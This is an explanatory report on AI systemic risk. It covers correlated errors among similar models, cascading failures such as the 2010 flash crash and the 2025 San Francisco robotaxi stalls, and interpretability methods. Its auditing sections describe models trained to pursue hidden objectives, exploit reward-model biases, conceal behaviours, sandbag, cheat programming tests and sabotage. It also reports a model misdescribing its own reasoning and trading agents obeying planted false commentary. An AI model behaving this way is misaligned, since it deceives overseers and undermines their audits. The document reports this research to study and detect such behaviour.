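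*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini et al., 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose 1,000 job applicants, half of them highly productive, all apply to two firms with 250 places each. Each firm uses an AI agent that reads either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative but contain random noise. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive. If both read the same source, the figure drops to 69%, or about 20 fewer highly productive people among the 500 hired. When both agents read CVs, for example, a highly productive applicant with a poor CV fails at both firms, with no second chance through the letters. An auditor who tested either firm's agent alone would find it just as accurate as when the two agents read different sources.

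Copies of the same model may still make the same choice when told to differ. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models to respond to open-ended prompts, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

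The models often reasoned correctly in writing that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. Pairing different models reduced the agreement, as did making the models' output more random or telling them to list many answers and pick one by chance. People were still better at choosing differently from one another at every randomness setting tried. Naming a city is very different from approving a mortgage, but the result is a reason to doubt that telling two banks' agents to "be original" will make them independent.

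### A shared input

The models in these experiments all read the same questions. Organisations share inputs too, such as a credit bureau's files, a price feed or a news service. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that investors might act alike because they were getting "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". Similar models make a shared input more dangerous, since they may misread it in the same way. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025) call this "monoculture collapse" and point out that it can happen inside one organisation that runs several agents.

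Ross and colleagues tested the effect of a shared input in a simulated market with one asset. The asset's fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were AI agents, which saw a noisy estimate of the fair value, and the rest bought and sold at random. Each round, the price rose or fell according to whether the traders had bought or sold more overall. The main measure was the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the fair value.

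At first the agents improved the market. They agreed with one another and were right, and the price stayed closer to the fair value as they replaced more of the random traders. With only AI traders, the average error was about 1.3 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then gave every agent the same eight pieces of commentary each round. Generic remarks about the market did no harm, and every trade moved the price towards the fair value. But when all eight were claims that the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high, the tracking error rose with the share of AI traders, and in an all-AI market it reached five to seven times the level produced by random traders alone. If the fair value had just risen to 120 while the price was still 100, an agent that cut the estimate by a quarter, to 90, would sell when it should have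 bought. Only 68% of Gemini's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's now moved the price towards the fair value. Sonnet was the most capable of the three by the paper's measures, but it did worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

This shows that a shared falsehood can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but the conditions were extreme. The commentary was unanimous, whereas real analysts disagree. It also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience to planted instructions. The agents were compared with random traders who read nothing, and human traders given eight identical false reports every round might have done badly too. The models were behind the current frontier, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 three months before the paper appeared. A stronger model might detect the false commentary, or it might follow a false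 but coherent argument more consistently.

Each simulated market used only one family of models, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have helped. Ross and colleagues use algebra to address this. They divide the variance of the remainders into a part shared within a model family, a part shared by all agents because of common circumstances, and a part unique to each agent. If these parts make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the total (invented figures), two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.7, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.3. Dividing a large population equally among four families cuts the first part to a quarter, so the risk floor falls from 70% of a single agent's variance to 40%. Adding more families cannot lower it below 30%, because all the agents receive the same news. The algebra also assumes that the part shared within one family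 is unrelated to the part shared within another, which is optimistic given what Kim and colleagues found.

A bank that wants to reduce its exposure to a false report may therefore gain more from a second data source than from a second model. It would have to check that the second source does not copy the first.

### When agreement is a benefit

The useful figure for judging common-cause failure is how often models agree when they are wrong, which Kim and colleagues measured. The overall rate of agreement reveals little, because good models often agree because they are both right, and that is no reason to diversify them. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never make the same mistake.

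Agreement can also be valuable in itself. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor should both keep to the same side, and it hardly matters which. The models' ability to match each other's choices would give them an advantage over people in such cases. Sharing suppliers also has a benefit, because the channel that carried CrowdStrike's faulty file to millions of computers normally delivers protection just as quickly.

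Better models can also lower the risk floor even as they grow more alike. The floor is ρσ², so a fall in variance (σ²) can outweigh a rise in correlation (ρ). If a new generation of models halved the variance in the trading experiment to 0.0105 and raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.8, the floor would drop from 0.010 to 0.0084. Ross and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on which change has the larger effect. Their evidence shows only that correlation rises with capability, which is not enough to establish that better models generally make the whole system riskier.

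Ross and colleagues propose auditing the correlation across many models as well as testing each one. An auditor would need several organisations' decisions on the same cases and a way to know which decisions were wrong, which no single bank can supply. A bank also has little reason to act on the findings by itself. If it switched to the second-best model to increase diversity, it would bear the whole loss in accuracy, while much of the benefit would go to the rest of the market.

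## How could AI systems in different sectors set off failures in one another?

A bank with its own model, supplier and data can still fail in a cascade, where trouble at one company spreads to others. The company that processes its payments may go down, or a rival may sell off bonds that both hold. Using different models protects less against cascades than against common-cause failures, because a payment that never arrives causes the same trouble whichever model the bank uses.

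A cascade begins with a trigger, such as a wrong price in a data feed. A link carries the price to a second system, which responds faster than people can intervene, perhaps by selling. The sale moves other prices, which triggers a third system. The cascade stops if any of these steps is missing. A wrong price that no software reads doesn't spread to other systems, and a clerk who has a few days to review it will probably correct it.

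### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow named two conditions that make a system prone to runaway failures. The first is complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, where steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so nobody has time to improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can wait a week. A nuclear plant meets both conditions, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable in the long run, however careful the staff. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds more interactions.

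Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that seemed to meet both conditions but had very few accidents. On US Navy aircraft carriers, crews trained constantly, duplicated important checks and reported their own small errors. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem took charge, regardless of rank. These "high-reliability organisations" are good evidence that accidents are not inevitable, but they are less reassuring about AI spreading across sectors. Nobody commands a chain that runs from a software company through a warehouse to a bank in the way a captain commands a carrier. The crews' methods also depend on people having time to notice that something is odd.

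AI agents could make failures spread more easily between organisations, since they act on messages immediately and can create connections that nobody planned. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that tight coupling lets minor disturbances grow into catastrophes, and that AI's opaque components and feedback loops make it harder to manage than finance. It classifies risks but does not measure them. Agents could also loosen the coupling, for example by finding a replacement supplier within minutes.

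### How far does a trigger spread?

The reach of a cascade depends on how many further events each event causes on average, a number usually written n. One trigger causes n events, each of those causes n more, and so on:

Expected total = 1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

With n = 0.5, one trigger leads to a total of two events, including the trigger itself. With n = 0.9 the total is ten, and with n = 0.99 it is a hundred. If n is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, though a real cascade ends when nothing is left that can fail.

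Hawkes models, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, add timing to this picture. Seismologists use them for aftershocks. Events arrive at a background rate μ, and each one raises the rate for a while:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the rate at time t, the tᵢ are the times of earlier events, and φ describes how the extra risk fades. The area under φ is n.

Links between sectors matter most when the sectors are already fragile. Suppose each failure in banking causes an average of 0.5 further failures in banking, and logistics behaves the same way (invented figures). A regulator who watches only one sector expects each initial failure to lead to two failures in total, counting the first. If each failure also causes 0.4 failures in the other sector, it causes 0.9 further failures overall, and the expected total rises to ten.

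A record with few cascades is only weak evidence that n, the average number of further events each event directly triggers, is low. In the standard Hawkes model, the chance that an event triggers nothing is e⁻ⁿ, which is 41% at n = 0.9. Many cascades would therefore end immediately, while a few very large ones would account for much of the average cascade size.

Nobody has a credible value of n for AI agents. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve use a Hawkes model for harm that spreads among agents built on a common foundation model. They describe their numbers as illustrative and calibration as the central open problem. Even good incident records might mislead, because events also cluster when they share a cause. If three AI services go down within an hour, the timestamps may look the same whether one outage overloaded the others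 or a network fault hit all three. Nagaraj and Lee model the shared shock and the contagion separately, but they add that the two can be hard to tell apart. If agents defer more to one another under stress, they start to move together even without a shared shock.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-studied cascade among automated systems took place in the American stock market before foundation models existed. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, as CNNMoney (2010) reported from the findings of two federal regulators.

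Prices were already volatile that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, quoted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

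High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position only briefly, bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to one another. Every resale counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures for one 14-second stretch, in which high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At the 9% rate, those trades alone would have led the algorithm to sell some 2,400 more contracts, about 12 times as many as the traders had kept.

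Arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares. They profit when two nearly equivalent assets have different prices, so they bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares and funds. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures and the main fund that tracks the index each fell by about 3%.

By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the futures began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. The drop had set off stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price reaches a set level, and there were few buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

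The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account over four days and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as before it. Those traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. An auditor who had tested each program separately might have passed them all. The data company Nanex disputed this account, arguing that the big seller had never submitted orders that would trade immediately, but later researchers found that half of its orders were of that kind. The official report relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

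### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The flash crash spread between markets but stayed within finance. A power cut in San Francisco set off a cascade that crossed sectors and passed through AI systems. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo was running hundreds of driverless taxis.

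Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, a check the company introduced out of caution when its fleet was smaller. During the blackout, requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

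A queue like this can appear suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute (an invented figure). At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. If demand doubles to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so a car that calls after half an hour has 600 requests ahead of it and blocks the road for 15 minutes while it waits.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the fleet numbered in the hundreds, so the figure more likely counts stoppages. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis obstructed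 firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

The overload then spread to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

It is hard to tell how much the robotaxis added to the disruption. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, and human drivers would have jammed some of those junctions anyway. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a company representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". At a city hearing in March, Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car. Without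 knowing the number of workers per car, outsiders cannot predict when the queue will form again.

Waymo says it can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights without requesting human confirmation. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes the human check in conditions that the designers once thought risky, and a mistaken message would now reach every car at once.

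### When AI agents deal with one another

Neither case involved agents negotiating or trading with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), the main survey of that subject, divides the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but act incompatibly, like two delivery robots that each wait for the other to pass. They conflict when their goals differ. For example, two manufacturers' purchasing agents might each hoard a scarce part and so create the shortage both companies feared. Agents collude when they cooperate at outsiders' expense, for instance when pricing agents keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Collusion is the hardest of the three to spot in an error log because the systems appear to be working normally.

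Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, examine two constructed scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, agents that trade power may herd, collude tacitly or develop a way of communicating that nobody designed. A scenario can show that a failure is conceivable, but not how often to expect it. Darius and colleagues describe research on the subject as only beginning.

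Most experiments with interacting agents involve trading. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market in which language models with different strategies, information and starting wealth submit orders. Unfilled orders stay on the book, so one agent can use up the offers another was counting on, much as happened with the buyers of E-minis. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, which makes each one predictable, but similar instructions could make many of them sell at once.

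*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compares language models with human traders in experimental markets, some with a single model and some with several competing models. The models kept prices near the asset's underlying value and produced only muted bubbles, whereas people in such experiments often produce large ones. The models' strategies also varied less than people's. A cascade needs a large initial disturbance or a strong response to a small one, and these agents seem to cause fewer disturbances themselves. Their uniformity is worrying mainly when something external disturbs them, such as a false report that they all read.

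The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working on a closer test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the models' decisions converge. BIS also plans to test whether stress amplifies this convergence and which interventions might change it. In June 2026 the project was still under way, with no results on its page.

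Evidence may not come from real markets soon either. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said that the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would protect their jobs for a while.

### Channels in finance

Finance has the most developed theory of how failures spread. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole. They match eleven existing features of AI against five familiar sources of crisis: institutions that cannot turn assets into cash quickly enough, common exposures, interconnection, services without substitutes, and debt. They judge that the difficulty of monitoring AI worsens all five, and that supplier concentration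 and model similarity each worsen four. They record whether each feature is connected to each source of crisis, but not how strongly.

When funds borrow to invest, a fall in prices can cause further falls. Suppose a fund owns assets worth $100 million, owes $80 million and has promised to keep its debt at or below 80% of its assets. If prices fall by 5%, the assets are worth $95 million and the fund's own stake drops from $20 million to $15 million. That stake supports only $75 million of assets, so the fund has to sell $20 million worth, about a fifth of what it holds. Its sales push prices down for other funds with similar promises. This can happen without AI, but AI could shorten the time between one sale and the next, and Cecchetti and colleagues fear that similar models would put many funds in the same position to begin with.

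They also describe how a loss of trust could spread failures. People are slow to rely on an algorithm and quick to abandon it after seeing it err. If someone discovered a flaw in a model that many institutions used, those institutions might all rush to undo the positions they had taken on its advice, including sound ones.

Flash crashes have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered, as Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, Adrian (2026) says the damage may not stay limited because AI could bring fast automated trading to less liquid markets, where the circuit breakers that protect stock exchanges may be weaker or absent.

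The European report gives little more than one plausible but hypothetical example of a failure spreading from another sector into finance. In that example, a failure in an AI system that runs an energy grid or telecoms network could paralyse payments and trading, and so "quickly turn into a financial crisis".

### One chain through four sectors

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a stock-control program to 40 warehouses. One of the company's AI agents tidies the code that handles dates, the automatic tests pass, and an engineer approves the change after a quick look. Overnight, the program starts marking fresh stock as expired. In the morning, the warehouse robots do not pick it and instead refer each item to a human supervisor. The supervisor soon has thousands waiting, and almost nothing leaves the buildings for two days.

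The AI agents that manage contracts for the warehouses' customers detect the missed deliveries and send breach notices and penalty claims. A lender's model treats legal claims and late payments as signs of distress, so it cuts credit to several warehouse operators. One of them can no longer pay its haulage firm, the firm's lorries stop, and a factory with no connection to the original program runs out of parts.

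| Link | Nearest thing that has happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software change stops physical operations | CrowdStrike's update disrupted airlines in 2024, and Waymo's cars stalled while waiting for human answers in 2025 | Observed, but not with an AI-written change as the trigger |
| Stoppage leads to contract claims | Businesses dispute who should pay for ordinary outages | Familiar between people, hypothetical between AI agents |
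| Claims lead a model to cut credit | Lenders already use automated scoring | Hypothetical as a response to a wave of automated claims |
| Lost credit causes another stoppage | Firms that run out of cash stop paying suppliers | Familiar, but without AI as the cause |

The third link is especially uncertain because, as Adrian points out, nobody has yet seen how AI-driven lending behaves in a credit downturn.

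The chain also has slow steps. A breach notice normally gives the other side days or weeks to respond, and a credit officer can call the warehouse and learn that the trouble was a bug. Most banks and law firms still keep people in charge of these steps, which probably protects against cascades more than any safeguard designed to prevent them. That protection shrinks if both firms let AI agents act alone to save time.

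Rough arithmetic suggests how much those people matter. If each of the four links has a one-in-five chance of passing the trouble on, the whole chain runs once in every 625 faulty changes. If automation raises each chance to one in two, it runs once in every 16. (The probabilities are invented, and in a recession all four might rise together.)

There is very little evidence for cascades of this kind, and no well-documented case in which an AI failure in finance, law, software or physical operations set off an AI failure in another of the four. The flash crash stayed within finance, the San Francisco cascade began with a fire, and the experiments simulate a single market. Evidence is scarce partly because few organisations have yet let agents act on one another's messages.

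Such a case may also be hard to recognise. The bank's file would show a borrower with mounting legal claims and a model that responded as intended. The customers' logs would show late deliveries and correctly drafted notices. Only someone who could compare the records of the software company, the warehouse, the law firms and the bank would find the change to the dates, and an ordinary audit of any one of them does not include that comparison.

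## What can be learned by examining a model's internals?

Suppose an auditor has traced the warehouse failure to the change in the dates and wants to know why the AI agent made that change. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the numbers the agent's model computed while it wrote the code. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The lists are exact and complete, but they have no labels explaining what the numbers represent.

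### Looking for one thing

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that recognises one thing in them. To detect forged employers' letters, for example, a bank could give its model 1,000 genuine letters and 1,000 forged ones and record the activation x at one layer for each. Training then finds weights w and a constant c that make the following formula give values near 1 for the forgeries and near 0 for the rest:

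Probability of forgery = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

Here w·x is the sum of each number in the activation multiplied by its weight. A probe adds very little computation, because the model computes x anyway. In October 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire reported on deploying probes at the technology company Rakuten to detect personal data.

A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about forgery, but not that the model uses it. The bank can test whether the model uses it by shifting the activation along the direction w and seeing whether the agent's recommendation changes. It should also check that the probe has not learned an incidental difference, such as the forged letters being shorter.

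Probes and more elaborate methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares these results to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. An auditor can guard against similar errors by running the same analysis on an untrained network and distrusting any finding that appears there too.

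### Splitting an activation into features

A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. Researchers who wanted to list a model's concepts without knowing them in advance began by examining individual neurons, the units that make up its layers. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

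*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation, called polysemanticity, from superposition, one possible explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron contributes to all three directions, so its value alone cannot identify the concept.

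Sparse dictionary methods try to recover the directions. The best-known kind, a sparse autoencoder, approximates each activation x as a constant plus a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a "feature", and a is its strength on the current token, which is zero for nearly all features. If x̂ stands for the right-hand side, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

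The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages using many features at once. In the two-neuron example, a strength of 1 on the second concept reproduces the activation (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. Strengths of 1, 2 and 1 on the three concepts also reproduce it, because the three directions sum to zero. The penalty is λ in the first case and 4λ in the second, so training favours the explanation with a single concept. People or other models then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

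Simplifying the description of a model's internals makes it less accurate. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions then available usually made a language model much worse. The altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### From Dallas to Austin

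*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for tracing how one feature leads to another, which a list of features does not show. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first have inferred that the state is Texas.

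To find out, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an autoencoder, which describes an activation, a transcoder imitates a calculation by using sparse features to predict the outputs of the model's neurons. Replacing the neurons with these features produces a "replacement model". Haiku's replacement model had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

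The researchers then adjusted the replacement model to match Haiku exactly on the Dallas prompt. Wherever the features fell short, they added the difference as an "error node", a correction that nobody can interpret. They also copied Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and held them fixed. This makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

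Influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5 (invented figures), it contributes 2. The activity of "say Austin" is the sum of all such contributions, provided the sum passes a threshold. The network of features and their influences on each other is called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software prunes the graph, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group and label the remaining features.

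In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features strengthened "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to strengthen "say Austin". Another path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. Haiku therefore seems to have both inferred the answer and used a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because an explanation that merely sounded right would probably not have predicted the new answer.

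Lindsey and colleagues also found Haiku misdescribing its own work. In one maths problem, its written steps appeared to confirm an answer the user had suggested, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from that answer.

### How much the traces leave out

The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding one circuit also took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. But other groups can use the method, since Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

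Much of the gap comes from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small experimental model and found that its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The test was deliberately hard and left out tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence. For Haiku, the features' normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, which is roughly the share of the neurons' output that they failed to reproduce.

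Error nodes stand in for the parts of a model's activity that the dictionary fails to capture, but they don't explain those parts. In one test, a user asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Auditors are especially interested in strange requests like this one, but a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to represent them badly.

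Holding attention fixed leaves other steps out of the graph. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph indicated that a feature had marked B as correct, but not how Haiku had recognised this.

A well-tested explanation of how a model works can still fail a new test. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features seem to handle the last digit and others the approximate size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. More generally, the replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but their responses differed more in later layers.

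### Searching for a hidden objective

The Anthropic researchers chose prompts for which they already had a good idea of what to look for, which an auditor may not have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested this harder task with a model they had trained to secretly exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Fictional documents in its training data described the biases, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. Marks and colleagues trained the model to cater to some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It began to cater to the others too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

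*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four human teams investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three of them found the objective. It also describes a different game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals, this time knowing its objective. One feature represented the biases from the fictional documents. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text discussed those biases, but it was also active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried. When they presented the same questions without the dialogue format, it was active in one of 100. The model also tended to add a rhyme about its own poem, which was one of the biases nobody had trained it to satisfy. When the researchers suppressed the bias features,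 the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to about 12%.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used agents for repeated attempts. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, partly because single agents tended to stick to an early guess. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results.

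AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using a milder or a tougher method. Training each behaviour in all four combinations produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it made ten final guesses and succeeded if any was right.

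| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied passages for the audited model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the audited model to write messages as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies varied openings for the audited model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing tool | No | 30.9% |
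| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Honesty steering was particularly harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

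Some failures came from the agent doing the investigating. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the current frontier, and a better investigator might use the same evidence more effectively. For now, AuditBench is the stronger guide to how the tools compare, because it covers 56 models, while the 2025 game covered one.

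Developers already audit their models before release, mostly by examining their behaviour. Anthropic used its auditing agents on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and its published assessment of the Claude 4 models details the findings of an agent that works by holding conversations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A person working with an automated agent correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging hid clear evidence in individual transcripts. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch one that had.

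### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed dictionaries and replacement models because they believed that neurons were too tangled to read directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped write some of the early papers on tangled neurons, argued that this belief was largely mistaken. According to the essay, design problems in an old image model had made its last layer nearly unreadable, and after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

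For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of the halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages are preliminary because they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

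Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion by looking at how neurons affect a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. Both times, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

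In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied and gave it to another model. Using only the description, that model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among most of an open model's neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

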